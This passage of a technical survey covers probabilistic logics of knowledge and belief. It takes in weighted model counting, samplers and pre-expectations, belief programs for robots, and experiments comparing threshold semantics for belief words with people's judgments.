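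The result contains no K, and the query follows exactly when Σ implies this result.

Suppose that all a robot knows is that it is holding object A or object B. Does it know that it does not know which? Let a mean that it is holding A, and b that it is holding B. The query is then K(¬Ka ∧ ¬Kb). Holding only B is compatible with Σ and makes a false, so Ka becomes "false". Kb becomes "false" for the same reason. This leaves K(true), which becomes "true", so the query follows.

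The probabilistic version uses a logic of only-believing. As in DS, the agent's state is a set of distributions, and B(φ : t) is true if all of them give φ probability t. "All the agent believes is φ₁ to degree t₁, φ₂ to degree t₂, …" means that the set contains exactly the distributions that give each φᵢ probability tᵢ. Step 3 replaces B(φ : t) with "true" if the weighted count of φ′ is t, and with "false" otherwise.

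Suppose that the robot gives a probability 0.8 and b probability 0.6, and treats them as independent. The query is

B(a ∧ B(a∧b : 0.48) : 0.8).

The weighted count of a∧b is 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48, so the inner formula is true. The outer formula then reduces to B(a : 0.8), which is also true. If the inner formula specified 0.47, it would be false, the outer conjunction would have probability 0, and the whole query would fail. Since the formulas require exact equality, the arithmetic must be exact, and an estimate from sampling would be nearly useless. To evaluate a threshold formula, one checks whether the weighted count is at least t.

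#### Assumptions and savings

The reduction assumes that the knowledge base gives a probability for every atomic sentence and makes all of them independent. For three or more sentences, the knowledge base must specify the probability of every conjunction, because pairwise independence does not fix the whole distribution. The robot's knowledge base then allows only one distribution. Liu and Belle explain that one can lift the independence assumption by adding auxiliary sentences, such as "correct" in the machine test, or by using weights other than the sentences' probabilities.

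For queries of bounded length, the first reduction needs a bounded number of satisfiability tests. In general, reasoning about only-knowing belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The probabilistic reduction needs a bounded number of weighted counts, each of which can be hard because counting models is the standard hard problem for the class #P.

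Compiling once helps when many short queries concern the same large knowledge base. Building the circuit may take exponential time, but each later query takes time polynomial in the circuit's size. Compiling helps most when the knowledge base contains constraints, such as the rules of a game or the links between auxiliary and original sentences. If it contains only independent sentences, there is almost nothing to compile, because the probability of a∧b depends only on the weights of a and b. Liu and Belle have not yet implemented their procedure, so there are no running times to compare with other methods.

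The procedure also extends to actions with random effects. Suppose the robot tries to pick up A but is equally likely to pick up B instead, and cannot tell which it did. For each of the two possible actions, the procedure uses regression to get a formula about the initial state, finds the formula's weighted count, and multiplies that count by ½. In the paper's example, the robot initially gives a and b probability ½ each. Picking up A leaves it holding A if it already held A or did not hold B, which has probability ¾. Picking up B always makes it let go of A. Its probability for holding A afterwards is therefore ½ · ¾ + ½ · 0 = 0.375. If each step has two alternatives, k steps require 2^k counts. The procedure does not cover sensing, or actions whose chances depend on the state, so it cannot handle the robot with the noisy sonar.

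#### Several agents

The reduction covers a single agent, whose beliefs are the same at every world it considers, so a formula such as B(a∧b : 0.48) can be replaced with "true" or "false". Alice's beliefs vary between the worlds that Bob considers, so a single truth value cannot replace B_Alice≥0.5 fault. In the machine test, however, we can replace it with the sentence "positive", which is true at exactly the same worlds. The weighted count of "positive" is 0.26, as before. In general, the replacement must describe all the observations that would give Alice the belief, and if she observes k true-or-false facts, there may be 2^k combinations to check.

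Only-believing is harder to define for several agents than for one. If all that Alice believes is p, she should have no opinion about what Bob believes, what Bob believes she believes, and so on. Feng and Lakemeyer explain that a structure covering every level of nested belief at once easily leads to a circular definition, so they use operators that specify all an agent believes up to a chosen depth. At depth 1, "all Alice believes is p" leaves open whether she knows that Bob knows q, but at depth 2 it implies that she does not.

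Papai and Kautz (2013), in *Modal Markov Logic for Multiple Agents*, start from a list of formulas with stated probabilities instead of a given model. They found that counting all combinations of facts and beliefs is infeasible for several agents. Even with all-or-nothing beliefs that obey KD45, one atomic sentence and two agents allow 18 combinations of facts and beliefs about facts. Including beliefs about the other agent's beliefs raises the number to 7,938, and one more level raises it to about 10⁷⁶. They group together all combinations that agree on the formulas of interest and assign probabilities to the groups. A program then only has to check whether each group is consistent. For a formula outside the chosen list, the groups generally determine only upper and lower bounds on its probability.

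## Translating between formulas and probabilistic programs

A formula of the aleatoric calculus translates directly into a probabilistic program, because each of its operators can be read as a sampling procedure. Conversely, one can turn a program into a formula for its expected result by working backwards through the code. Robot programs that branch on the robot's degrees of belief also combine formulas and programs, as do logics for people who are unsure what a program does.

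### From a formula to a sampler

The function below takes a formula and a world, and returns true or false. `flip(r)` returns true with probability r, and `draw` picks a world from a distribution.

```
sample(⊤, w)           = true
sample(⊥, w)           = false
sample(x, w)           = flip(f_w(x))
sample((α ? β : γ), w) = if sample(α, w) then sample(β, w)
                         else sample(γ, w)
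sample((α | β)_i, w)   = repeat
                             u := draw(μ_i(w,·))
                         until sample(β, u)
                         return sample(α, u)
```

The last clause follows the protocol that French and colleagues describe for conditional expectation. For E_i α, whose condition is ⊤, the loop stops after one draw.

If the program stops with probability 1, its chance of returning true equals the formula's value. The proof is by induction on the formula:

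1. For ⊤, ⊥ and atomic sentences, the claim holds by definition.
2. For (α ? β : γ), separate calls use separate random draws. The chance of returning true is therefore P_w(α)·P_w(β) + (1 − P_w(α))·P_w(γ), which is the formula's value.
3. For (α | β)_i, let b = E_i(β) be the chance that β comes out true in one round of the loop. Let a = E_i(α∧β) be the chance that β comes out true and α then does too at the same world. The program returns true after exactly n failed rounds with probability (1−b)ⁿ·a. Adding this up over all n gives a/b, which is the formula's value.

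The loop takes 1/b rounds on average. In the machine test, (fault | positive)_Bob makes Bob draw worlds until he gets one with a positive result. This takes 1/0.26 ≈ 3.8 draws on average, and the program then returns true with probability 9/13. The method is very slow when the condition is rare. With ten independent machines, the program would need about 700,000 draws on average to find a world where all ten tests are positive.

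### What a sampler cannot do

The translation fails for the box, (⊥ | ¬α)_i. Its program draws worlds until it finds one where α is false, and then returns false. The program can never return true, because it runs forever when α is certain. For the patient who gives the healthy world a weight of 0.001, the program for "□ ill" takes 1,000 draws on average to return false.

No other sampling program would work either. Suppose a program can only draw worlds from the agent's distribution, and always stops and returns true when α is certain. Then for some n, it returns true within n draws more than half the time. If a world where α is false is now given a tiny weight, the first n draws will probably all miss it, so the program will still sometimes return true, although the box is now false.

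The same argument rules out samplers for threshold formulas, whose value jumps from 0 to 1 when a probability reaches r. To evaluate a threshold formula, a program needs the probability itself, which takes a nested query:

```
Bob's query:
    w := draw(Bob's distribution)
    a := Alice's probability for "fault" at w    (the inner query)
    return a ≥ 0.5
```

Bob's query returns true with probability 0.26, as before. If the inner query estimates Alice's probability by sampling, it can produce the nested-threshold errors described in the previous section.

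### Agents who simulate each other

In 2014 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used nested queries to model agents who reason about each other's reasoning. Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025), in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, analyse one of their examples. Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two places but cannot communicate. Both know how popular each place is, and each tries to predict the other's choice:

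- Bob at depth 0 picks a place at random according to its popularity.
- Alice at depth n picks a place in the same way, simulates Bob at depth n−1, and starts again if the two places differ.
- Bob at depth n does the same with a simulation of Alice at depth n.

Suppose the places have popularity 0.6 and 0.4. Alice at depth 1 chooses them with probabilities proportional to 0.6² and 0.4², so she chooses the more popular place with probability 0.69. Bob at depth 1 uses the cubes, so he chooses it with probability 0.77. In general, Alice's probabilities at depth n are proportional to the 2n-th powers of the popularities, and Bob's to the (2n+1)-th powers. At depth 5, Bob chooses the more popular place with probability 0.99. If the places are equally popular, both agents choose each place with probability ½ at every depth.

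Jacobs and colleagues derive these powers with string diagrams, in which boxes stand for random operations and wires carry values between them. A comparator joins two wires and keeps only the runs where they carry the same value. A shaded box rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The program for Bob at depth n has one shaded box inside another for each level of simulation, but all the inner ones can be removed because rescaling Alice's prediction multiplies the weights of both places by the same constant, which the outer rescaling cancels. At depth 5, running the nested loops as written calls the depth-0 version of Bob about 270 times on average, while the formula only requires raising two numbers to the eleventh power.

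The main new rule removes a shaded box. If a program draws a random value and conditions on it equaling x, the result is always x, as long as x had positive probability. The program can therefore skip the draw.

Removing an inner rescaling can change the answer when the inner query depends on a value drawn by the outer query. In the machine test, Bob draws a world, and Alice's inner query then draws worlds until one has the same test result as Bob's. His expectation of her degree of belief is 0.20. Without the inner rescaling, a mismatch would make Bob draw again too. He would then be conditioning on two independent draws having the same test result, which favours negative results, and the answer would fall to 0.10. The rescaling constants do not cancel because they differ between the two results: 0.26 for a positive result and 0.74 for a negative one.

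### From a program to its expected result

Propositional dynamic logic, or PDL, has modal operators for programs instead of agents. The formula [π]φ means that φ is true in every state where the program π can stop, and ⟨π⟩φ means that φ is true in at least one such state. In 1985 Dexter Kozen published a probabilistic version in which formulas have numerical values. In this version, ⟨π⟩f is the expected value of the quantity f when π stops, so the diamond is an average, as it is in Riesz modal logic.

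Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan use the same averages to prove that programs are correct. Given a quantity f that matters at the end of a program, their weakest pre-expectation, wp(π, f), is the expected value of f as a function of the state in which π starts. The rules work backwards from the last instruction:

| Program | wp(program, f) |
|---|---|
| do nothing | f |
| x := e | f with e in place of x |
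| x := flip(r) | r times f with x true, plus 1−r times f with x false |
| π₁ ; π₂ | wp(π₁, wp(π₂, f)) |
| if c then π₁ else π₂ | wp(π₁, f) where c is true, and wp(π₂, f) where c is false |
| while c do π | the least X that equals wp(π, X) where c is true and f where c is false |

The rule for loops needs some explanation. Take the loop in which Bob draws worlds until the test result is positive, and let f be 1 if the machine is faulty and 0 otherwise. Let x be the expected value of f at the start of a round. With probability 0.18 the round produces a fault and a positive result, so f is 1. With probability 0.08 the result is positive without a fault, so f is 0. With probability 0.74 the result is negative and the loop starts again. So

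x = 0.18 · 1 + 0.08 · 0 + 0.74 · x,

which gives x = 0.18/0.26 = 9/13. This is the value of (fault | positive)_Bob, so working backwards from the program leads back to the formula.

One can also approach the answer from below by limiting the number of rounds and counting unfinished runs as 0. One round gives 0.18, two give 0.18 + 0.74 · 0.18 = 0.313, and three give 0.412. The values approach 9/13 as the number of rounds grows.

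A guessed number is an upper bound if one more round of the loop does not increase it. For example, 0.7 passes this check because 0.18 + 0.74 · 0.7 = 0.698, while 0.69 fails because the same calculation gives 0.6906. A guess that passes is a loop invariant, and invariants are useful for loops whose equation nobody can solve exactly.

If a positive result were impossible, the equation would be x = x, which is true for every number. McIver and Morgan take the least solution, 0, so runs that never stop contribute nothing. But the aleatoric calculus gives the corresponding formula the value 1.

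### Formulas that contain loops

The aleatoric calculus has no general loops. French's *Aleatoric Propositions* adds a fixed-point operator, F X.α, which behaves like a program that restarts whenever it reaches X. The variable X may not occur in the "if" part of a conditional. This makes α's value a linear function of X's value x, of the form h + i·x, where h is α's value when x is 0 and i is the slope. The value of F X.α is the solution of x = h + i·x, which is h/(1−i). If i is 1, every x is a solution, and French chooses ½. The formula F X.X, a loop that only restarts, therefore serves as a fair coin.

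John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin is also a formula of this kind. One flips the coin twice, reports heads for heads-tails and tails for tails-heads, and otherwise starts again:

F X.(A ? (A ? X : ⊤) : (A ? ⊥ : X)).

If A has the value a, then h is a(1−a) and 1−i is 2a(1−a), so the value is ½ for any bias. The method takes 1/(a(1−a)) flips on average, which is 4 for a fair coin and about 11 for one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time.

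French's longer example is a tie-break in tennis. Venus serves once, then Serena serves twice, then Venus twice, and so on, until one player is two points ahead. Let V mean that Venus wins a point on her own serve and S that Serena wins a point on hers. The formula for Venus winning is

F X.(V ? (S ? R : ⊤) : (S ? ⊥ : R)),

where R is (S ? (V ? X : ⊥) : (V ? ⊤ : X)). R covers the third and fourth points, which the players need only if they are level after two. If V has the value v and S the value s, the formula has the value

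v(1−s) / (v + s − 2vs).

The numerator is the chance that Venus wins both of the first two points, and the denominator is the chance that either player wins both. With v = 0.7 and s = 0.6, Venus wins the tie-break with probability 0.28/0.46, or about 0.61.

#### Which functions the formulas can compute

Both results are rational functions, meaning ratios of polynomials. French proves that this is true of every formula, with or without loops.

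The converse builds on work by Elchanan Mossel and Yuval Peres on coin-flipping procedures. Suppose that f(x) = ℓ(x)/m(x), where ℓ and m are sums of terms xᵃ(1−x)ᵇ with a+b = k and non-negative whole-number coefficients, and no coefficient in ℓ is larger than the matching one in m. A program can then flip the coin k times, along with enough fair coins to provide the branches it needs. For each term, it returns true on as many branches as the coefficient in ℓ, returns false on as many as the difference between the two coefficients, and starts again on the rest. For example, to return true with probability x²/(x² + (1−x)²), a program can flip the coin twice, return the result if the flips agree, and start again if they differ.

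French states the converse for every rational function that stays strictly between 0 and 1 when its variables do. This is too general when there are two or more variables. The function ((x−½)² + y)/2 meets the condition, but as y approaches 0 it approaches (x−½)²/2, which is zero at x = ½ and positive elsewhere. No formula behaves like this, because a sum of positive terms xᵃ(1−x)ᵇ cannot be zero at only one point between 0 and 1. In *Reasoning about Chance*, French excludes this counterexample by restating the theorem for functions that also stay strictly between 0 and 1 when variables take the values 0 and 1.

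M. S. Keane and G. L. O'Brien showed in 1994 that coin-flipping procedures with unlimited memory can also produce many continuous functions that are not rational, such as the square root of x. A loop that restarts from the beginning each time does not have unlimited memory.

### Proving that two loops are equivalent

The tie-break formula has a shorter equivalent, F X.(V ? (S ? X : ⊤) : (S ? ⊥ : X)), which starts again after two points instead of four. To prove such equations, the system in *Reasoning about Chance* has sixteen axioms and rules. Its basic operations are negation, conjunction, the fixed-point operator and a fair choice, α ◁▷ β, which tests one of α and β at random. One of the less obvious axioms is

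(α∧β) ◁▷ (α∨β) ≃ α ◁▷ β.

French gives the example of a game in which a player with a biased coin can flip it once and win on heads, or flip it twice. If the player flips twice, a fair random choice determines whether one head is enough to win or both flips must be heads. The chance of winning is the same whether the player flips once or twice.

Two rules deal with loops. The elimination rule unrolls a loop once, so F X.β equals β with F X.β in place of X. The introduction rule works in reverse, so α equals F X.β whenever α equals β with α in place of X. For the tie-break, let σ be the short formula. Unrolling σ twice gives four points followed by σ. The swap equation of the earlier calculus puts the third and fourth points in the right order, so σ equals the long formula by the introduction rule.

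The introduction rule needs the side condition that β is not equivalent to X. Without it, every α would equal F X.X, and the system would prove that all formulas have the same value. French treats the condition as an oracle and admits that it is somewhat circular. Applying the rule requires knowing that two formulas are not equivalent, but the system proves only equivalences. An equation derived with the rule might also help prove that β was equivalent to X after all.

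French's soundness proof checks the axioms and rules one at a time, mostly by multiplying out both sides. But the side condition on the introduction rule is too weak for the models in that paper, where atomic sentences may have the value 1. The system proves ⊥ ≃ A∧⊥. The formula A∧X is not equivalent to X, so it meets the side condition, and the rule gives ⊥ ≃ F X.(A∧X). When A has the value 1, the right side is an endless loop with the value ½, while the left side is 0.

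There are two ways to restore soundness. One is to keep atomic values strictly between 0 and 1, as *Aleatoric Propositions* does. One can then check the side condition by calculating β's rational function and comparing it with x. The other, which French mentions, is to require β to be a fair choice between two formulas, only one of which contains X. The loop then has at least a one-half chance of stopping in each round, so its value is always unique. However, French is unsure whether the restricted rule would be general enough.

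The first remedy excludes a useful formula. French uses endless loops to define an operator that has value 1 if α has value 1, and 0 otherwise. The definition relies on F X.(α∧X), which has value ½ when α is certain and 0 when it is not. (The printed version has → where it needs ∧.) No sampler can implement this definition, because it would have to return the result of a fair coin flip after looping forever.

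Whether the system is complete is still an open question. French plans to prove completeness by reducing every formula to a normal form that corresponds to a rational function in lowest terms, and by proving each step of the reduction inside the system.

### Programs that branch on beliefs

A robot with noisy sensors can branch on how confident it is that it is close to a wall, but not on whether it actually is. In *ALLEGRO*, Belle and Levesque present a programming language for such robots. Tests in the language can refer to the robot's expected value for a quantity, its degree of belief in a sentence, and its confidence that a quantity lies within a given distance of its expected value.

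In their example, a robot wants to be between 2 and 6 units from a wall. Its distance h could initially be anything from 2 to 12, with a uniform distribution. Sonar readings have a standard deviation of 4, and movements have a standard deviation of 1. The program is:

```
until belief(2 ≤ h ≤ 6) > 0.8:
    until confidence(h, 0.4) > 0.8:
        read the sonar
    move forward by expected(h) − 4
```

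Belle and Levesque show a run in which the robot takes only two sonar readings before each move. This is inconsistent with the stated noise level, at which the robot would need about 160 readings to be 80 per cent sure of its distance to within 0.4.

The interpreter stores a large sample of possible distances, each with a weight. After a sonar reading, it multiplies each weight by the likelihood of that reading at that distance. For a noisy movement, it draws a separate outcome for each stored distance and adjusts the weight by the likelihood of that outcome. An earlier system by Belle and Levesque used regression, which adds a variable for every noisy action and becomes impractical after thousands of such actions.

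#### Checking a belief program in advance

Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), in *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, ask whether an algorithm can check such programs before a robot runs them. In their example, a robot starts at position 0 and looks for coffee, which is at position 2. At first the robot thinks it is equally likely to be at position 0 or 1. It repeatedly senses whether it is at the coffee and tries to move one step east, until it is certain it has arrived. One might want to know whether the robot has more than a 0.05 chance of becoming certain within two steps, or whether it is almost sure to become certain eventually. The answers depend on both where the robot is and what it believes.

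Liu and Lakemeyer express these properties in a modal logic of belief and action with operators for "eventually" and "always". They call the decidability results "strongly negative", but they find a decidable special case. Checking every belief state is impossible because noisy sensing and acting can lead to infinitely many.

#### Pre-expectations over belief states

Even without a general algorithm, one can prove properties of particular programs by hand. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2025) extends weakest pre-expectations to pBLIMP, a language whose programs track a probability distribution over the possible states of their environment.

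In one example, a patient has a disease with probability 0.9. Each round of treatment cures a sick patient with probability 0.25. After each round, the doctor performs a test that is right 95 per cent of the time. Treatment continues until the probability that the patient is sick is at most q.

After the first treatment, the probability of disease is 0.9 · 0.75 = 0.675. A positive test result then has probability 0.6575 and raises the probability of disease to about 0.975, while a negative result has probability 0.3425 and lowers it to about 0.099. A negative result is therefore enough to discharge the patient if q is 0.1, but not if q is 0.05.

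In this calculus, the quantity F at the end of the program is a function of the whole belief state instead of a single world. It can therefore involve thresholds. Three rules differ from those of McIver and Morgan:

- When the program samples a hidden variable, the belief state changes in only one way, and the rule evaluates F at the new belief state.
- When the program observes a variable, the rule averages over all possible observations. For each one, it conditions the belief state on the observation and weights the result by the observation's probability.
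- When the program branches on whether a probability lies in some interval, the rule uses the branch that the current belief state selects.

Most probabilistic languages condition on one observation that the programmer fixes in advance. Averaging over all possible observations instead makes it possible to assess a treatment plan before anyone knows the test results.

Gürtler and Kaminski use an invariant to bound the chance of discharging a sick patient. Its value is q while the patient is in care and the current probability of disease after discharge. A round that continues treatment leaves the value at q, and a round that ends in discharge replaces it with a probability of at most q, because the program discharges the patient only when the probability is that low. Since no round increases the invariant, the chance that the program ends with a sick patient is at most q. The paper's overview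 states the bound as "less than q", which is slightly too strong, because when q is 0.9 the program discharges the patient immediately and the chance is exactly 0.9.

The bound does not guarantee that treatment ends. If q is 0, the program never discharges anyone, because the probability of disease never reaches 0. The chance of discharging a sick patient is then 0 only because no one is discharged.

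The soundness theorem for the calculus states that its rules give the expected value of F over the belief states in which the program can stop. A second theorem states that belief states are accurate, meaning that among runs that end in a belief state β, the true state is σ with probability β(σ). A claim about the program's beliefs is therefore also a claim about the patient, if the probabilities written into the program are right.

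### Beliefs about what a program does

A programmer who reviews and tests code without fully verifying it has some degree of confidence that it works. *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (Logan, 2026) introduces PEDAL, a logic for this kind of confidence. The program itself can be deterministic even though the agent, Anne, is unsure how it behaves.

PEDAL builds on PDL, with an added operator for "in every state". A PDL model fixes which states each basic program can lead to. A PEDAL model instead has a probability distribution over program valuations, each of which specifies one possible set of outcomes for the basic programs at every state. The formula Pr(γ) ≥ r is true at a state if the valuations that make γ true there have a total probability of at least r. Each valuation acts as a world that Anne considers possible. The states and the facts about them stay the same across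 valuations, so any sentence that does not mention programs has probability 0 or 1. Probability operators cannot be nested, so the logic does not cover beliefs about other programmers' beliefs.

#### Two beliefs of 60 per cent

In Logan's opening example, Anne is 60 per cent sure of each of two claims:

- whenever A is true, running p makes B true
- whenever C is true, running q makes D true.

A combined program r runs p if A is true and q if C is true, and can run either one if both are true. How sure should Anne be that r always makes B or D true?

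If the claims about p and q are both true, so is the claim about r. By the r+s−1 rule, its probability is therefore at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

Logan gives a model to show that no higher bound follows. It has two states. A and C are true only in the first, and B and D only in the second. Run from the first state, a program that works moves to the second, and one that fails stays where it is. Suppose that only p works with probability 0.4, only q works with probability 0.4, and both work with probability 0.2. Then each program works with probability 0.6, but r is reliable only when both do, which has probability 0.2. (The printed weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in the wrong order, and make p work with probability 0.8.)

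So Anne's two beliefs are consistent with any probability from 0.2 to 1. Logan treats 0.2 as the highest confidence she should have as well as the lowest, writing that Anne "ought not be more than 20% sure" without further information, but this does not follow from her beliefs. If p and q always work or fail together, the probability is at least 0.6, and it is 1 if, whenever they fail to do their own jobs, p makes D true and q makes B true.

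The paper's conclusion defends the ceiling on the grounds that Anne's stated judgments warrant no greater confidence. But the same reasoning would apply to the claim that r is unreliable, for which the best provable lower bound is 0. Anne would then have to be at most 20 per cent sure that r is reliable and 0 per cent sure that it is not, although the two probabilities must add up to 1. PEDAL provides a guaranteed minimum, and to go beyond it Anne needs information about how the failures of p and q are related.

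#### Completeness of PEDAL

Logan proves that PEDAL is sound and weakly complete. The axioms are those of PDL inside the probability operator and simple laws of probability outside it. The infinitary rule has the same role as Zhou's limit rule. Logan expects a finitary version to be possible if one limits the probabilities to finitely many values or bounds the number of states.

The completeness proof builds a model, as usual, from maximal consistent subsets of a finite list of formulas, but it must produce many program valuations on the same set of states. Logan gets them by permuting the maximal consistent sets that agree on everything except programs. Some of these permutations break the link between a state and the states that "in every state" refers to. For example, a set containing "in every state, p makes B true" can be linked to one containing "p may fail to make B true", so the lemma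 about the "in every state" operator is false as stated.

The theorem itself is still true, because one can build the valuations in another way:

1. Add to the list, for each combination of truth values of the atomic sentences, the claim that some state has that combination. None of these claims mentions programs, so the axioms give each of them probability 0 or 1.
2. For each maximal consistent set that fits the sentences with probability 1, build a separate finite PDL model with a state where the set is true. All these models then contain the same kinds of states.
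3. Duplicate states until every model has equally many of each kind, and match them up. The models now share one set of states and differ only in what the programs do.
4. Give each of the resulting valuations the highest probability that the axioms guarantee for its maximal consistent set.

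## Comparing the semantics with people's judgments about belief

Under the threshold operator, "Ann believes it will rain" is true when her probability for rain is high enough. Whether English speakers use "believes" this way is an empirical question. Linguists have studied it by asking which inferences with probability words sound valid. Cognitive scientists have had people watch someone's behaviour and then rate sentences about that person.

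### Inferences with "probably" and "likely"

Linguists long analysed probability words without numbers. *Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2021) calls Angelika Kratzer's 1991 account the dominant approach. In her account, speakers rank worlds, and a sentence φ is at least as likely as a sentence ψ if, for every accessible world where ψ is true, some accessible world where φ is true ranks at least as high.

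Seth Yalcin showed that Kratzer's account makes some bad inferences valid, as Holliday and Icard (2013) explain in *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*. In the race between three equally good horses, the three worlds, one for each possible winner, have the same rank, so the account makes "horse 1 wins" at least as likely as "horse 2 or horse 3 wins", although the chances are ⅓ and ⅔.

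Yalcin and Daniel Lassiter used probabilities instead. Comparisons such as "more likely than" compare two probabilities, and "probably φ" means that φ has a probability above one half. *A vector logic for intensional formal semantics* (2026) restates this definition of "probably". Holliday and Icard list thirteen patterns of inference that sound valid and three that do not, and the semantics based on probabilities matches these judgments in all sixteen cases.

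But a better ranking account also gets all sixteen right. For φ to be at least as likely as ψ, Holliday and Icard require each ψ-world to have its own φ-world of at least equal rank. The world where horse 1 wins can match only one of the other two, which blocks the bad inference. The method needs a restriction on infinite models. If all the whole numbers have equal rank, matching each n with 2n makes "the number is even" at least as likely as "the number is even or odd". Marushak, in *Probability Modals and Infinite Domains*, disputes the common view that the ranking account weakens the case for probabilities. Sentences such as "there is a 70 per cent chance of rain" are hard to interpret with a ranking alone.

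Intuitions about inference cannot settle how much of probability theory the words involve. Consider four claims about who will win the World Cup:

- Argentina or England is more likely to win than China or Denmark.
- Brazil or China is more likely to win than Argentina or Denmark.
- Denmark is more likely to win than Argentina or China.
- Argentina, China or Denmark is more likely to win than Brazil or England.

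No probability distribution makes all four comparisons true, because each team appears as often on one side as on the other. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg used this example against de Finetti's conditions, and any such example needs at least five possibilities. Holliday and Icard doubt that English speakers have strong intuitions about it. Speakers also make judgments that no distribution allows. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people sometimes rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. Under a probabilistic semantics, such judgments have to be mistakes.

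### Evidence about the thresholds

A fixed threshold is harder to defend than the use of probabilities. *Talking about probability* (2015) cites experiments in which people's willingness to call an event "probable" or "likely" depended on the number of alternatives. For example, a horse with a 40 per cent chance may seem likely to win against ten rivals but not against one. The usual response is to let the threshold vary with context.

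"Might" raises a different problem. For Yalcin, "it might rain" is true if it rains at some accessible world, whereas Lassiter requires the probability of rain to exceed a threshold. If the threshold is 0.01 and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, Lassiter's clause makes "one of the first twenty tickets might win" true, but makes "this ticket might win" false of every ticket.

Thresholds also leave out part of what people convey. "The key is likely in box 1 or box 2" suggests that it could be in either. But if box 1 has probability 0.9 and box 2 has probability 0, the disjunction still meets a threshold of 0.9. Santorio and Romoli (2017), in *Probability and implicatures*, give a single account of this effect for "possible", "likely" and "certain". If the suggestion is an implicature, something a speaker implies without saying it, the truth clause doesn't have to change.

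Nested probability words challenge the semantics more directly. Under introspection, an agent is certain of its own degrees of belief, so "I think it might be likely to rain" reduces to "I think it likely to rain", but the English sentences do not seem equivalent. Moss, in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary* (2015), argues that existing theories handle such combinations badly, and treats the meaning of a sentence as a set of probability measures instead of a set of worlds.

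### From an English sentence to a score

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) tested a threshold semantics against people's ratings in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Their "epistemic language of thought" defines belief words by the probability Pr(A, φ) that agent A gives to φ. "A believes φ" means that Pr(A, φ) is at least 0.75, and "A knows φ" adds that φ is true. In "A believes φ might be true", the threshold for "might", 0.20, replaces the one for "believes".

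In the experiment, a player moves through a maze on a grid to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be in closed boxes. The model evaluates "The player believes that box 3 is empty" in four steps:

1. A language model, LLaMa 3.1 8B, translates the sentence into `believes(player, formula(empty(box3)))`, where `formula` marks a part without belief words. A grammar prevents it from producing anything outside the formal language.
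2. The definition of "believes" turns this into Pr(player, empty(box3)) ≥ 0.75.
3. The program lists the possible combinations of the player's goal, the contents of the boxes and the player's initial beliefs. It assumes that the player drops possibilities that conflict with what it sees, and usually takes the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal. Combinations that make the observed moves probable gain weight.
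4. The formula is true in some combinations and false in others. Its score is P(moves | true) / (P(moves | true) + P(moves | false)), as if true and false had been equally likely beforehand. If the moves had probability 0.6 when the formula is true and 0.2 when it is false, the score would be 0.75.

The score is the probability an observer assigns to a threshold formula about someone else's beliefs, such as the 0.26 that Bob assigns to Alice thinking a fault is more likely than not.

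In one scenario, the player first walks away from box 3, and both the model and the participants rate the sentence above 0.5. The player then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3, and both ratings fall. The rating for "The player initially believed that box 3 was empty" falls less. The player may have been sure at first that box 3 was empty, or may only have thought that box 2 was a better place to look.

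### How well the scores match people's ratings

Ying and colleagues built 20 scenarios and had 42 people write sentences about the player's beliefs. After exclusions, 241 sentences about current beliefs and 228 about initial ones remained. Another 94 people rated sentences about current beliefs from 1 to 7, and 104 rated sentences about initial beliefs. Each scenario had five sentences of each kind, three plausible and two implausible. The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and the average human ratings.

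| Model | All | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Player does not plan ahead | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Player has only true beliefs | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best version | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best version | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The full model's correlation rises to 0.81 with translations made by hand. The version with only true beliefs is equivalent to the full model that Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed earlier in 2024 in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are also from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to current systems.

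These results are good evidence that people judge belief sentences by working out what would explain a person's actions, but much weaker evidence for the thresholds. Ying and colleagues chose the thresholds to maximise the correlation with the same ratings, starting from values in earlier research and moving each by at most 0.2. Even with the worst thresholds in that range, the correlation was 0.71, so most of the fit comes from the inferences about beliefs and goals.

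Many different thresholds also give the same results in the model. To keep the calculation manageable, the model builds each initial belief from three equal weights, so a sentence about the boxes can only have an initial probability of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1.

| Word | Fitted threshold | Initial probabilities that pass |
|---|---|---|
| could, might | at least 0.20 | ⅓, ⅔, 1 |
| may | at least 0.30 | ⅓, ⅔, 1 |
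| likely | at least 0.70 | 1 |
| believes | at least 0.75 | 1 |
| should | at least 0.80 | 1 |
| certain, must | at least 0.95 | 1 |

For initial beliefs, "likely", "believes" and "certain" therefore have the same truth condition. A fitted value of 0.75 for "believes" means only that the threshold lies above ⅔. Fitting changed just two starting values, raising "likely" from 0.60 to 0.70 and "uncertain" from 0.50 to 0.70. Both changes cross ⅔, so they affect which beliefs count as likely or uncertain.

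The thresholds also seem to shift with context. In one scenario, the player heads confidently for box 3, yet participants rated "The player is unsure which box has a key" highly. They also seemed to accept "might" and "may" for very unlikely possibilities. A related problem would appear with more boxes. If there were six equally likely boxes, each would have probability ⅙, so at a threshold of 0.20 the player would not think that the key might be in any particular one.

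The definition of "knows" matches people's judgments least well. For sentences about what the player initially knew, the correlation is only 0.31, even with hand-made translations. In one scenario, the player walks past two boxes straight to a third. The model gives less than 50 per cent to "The player does not know which box contains a red key", because it counts a confident belief that may well be true as possible knowledge. Participants gave the sentence more than 50 per cent, apparently because the player had not yet looked inside. Ying and colleagues conclude that people expect knowledge to have a justification, such as having seen the fact.

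The language does not allow one belief operator inside another, so the experiment leaves sentences about beliefs about beliefs untested.

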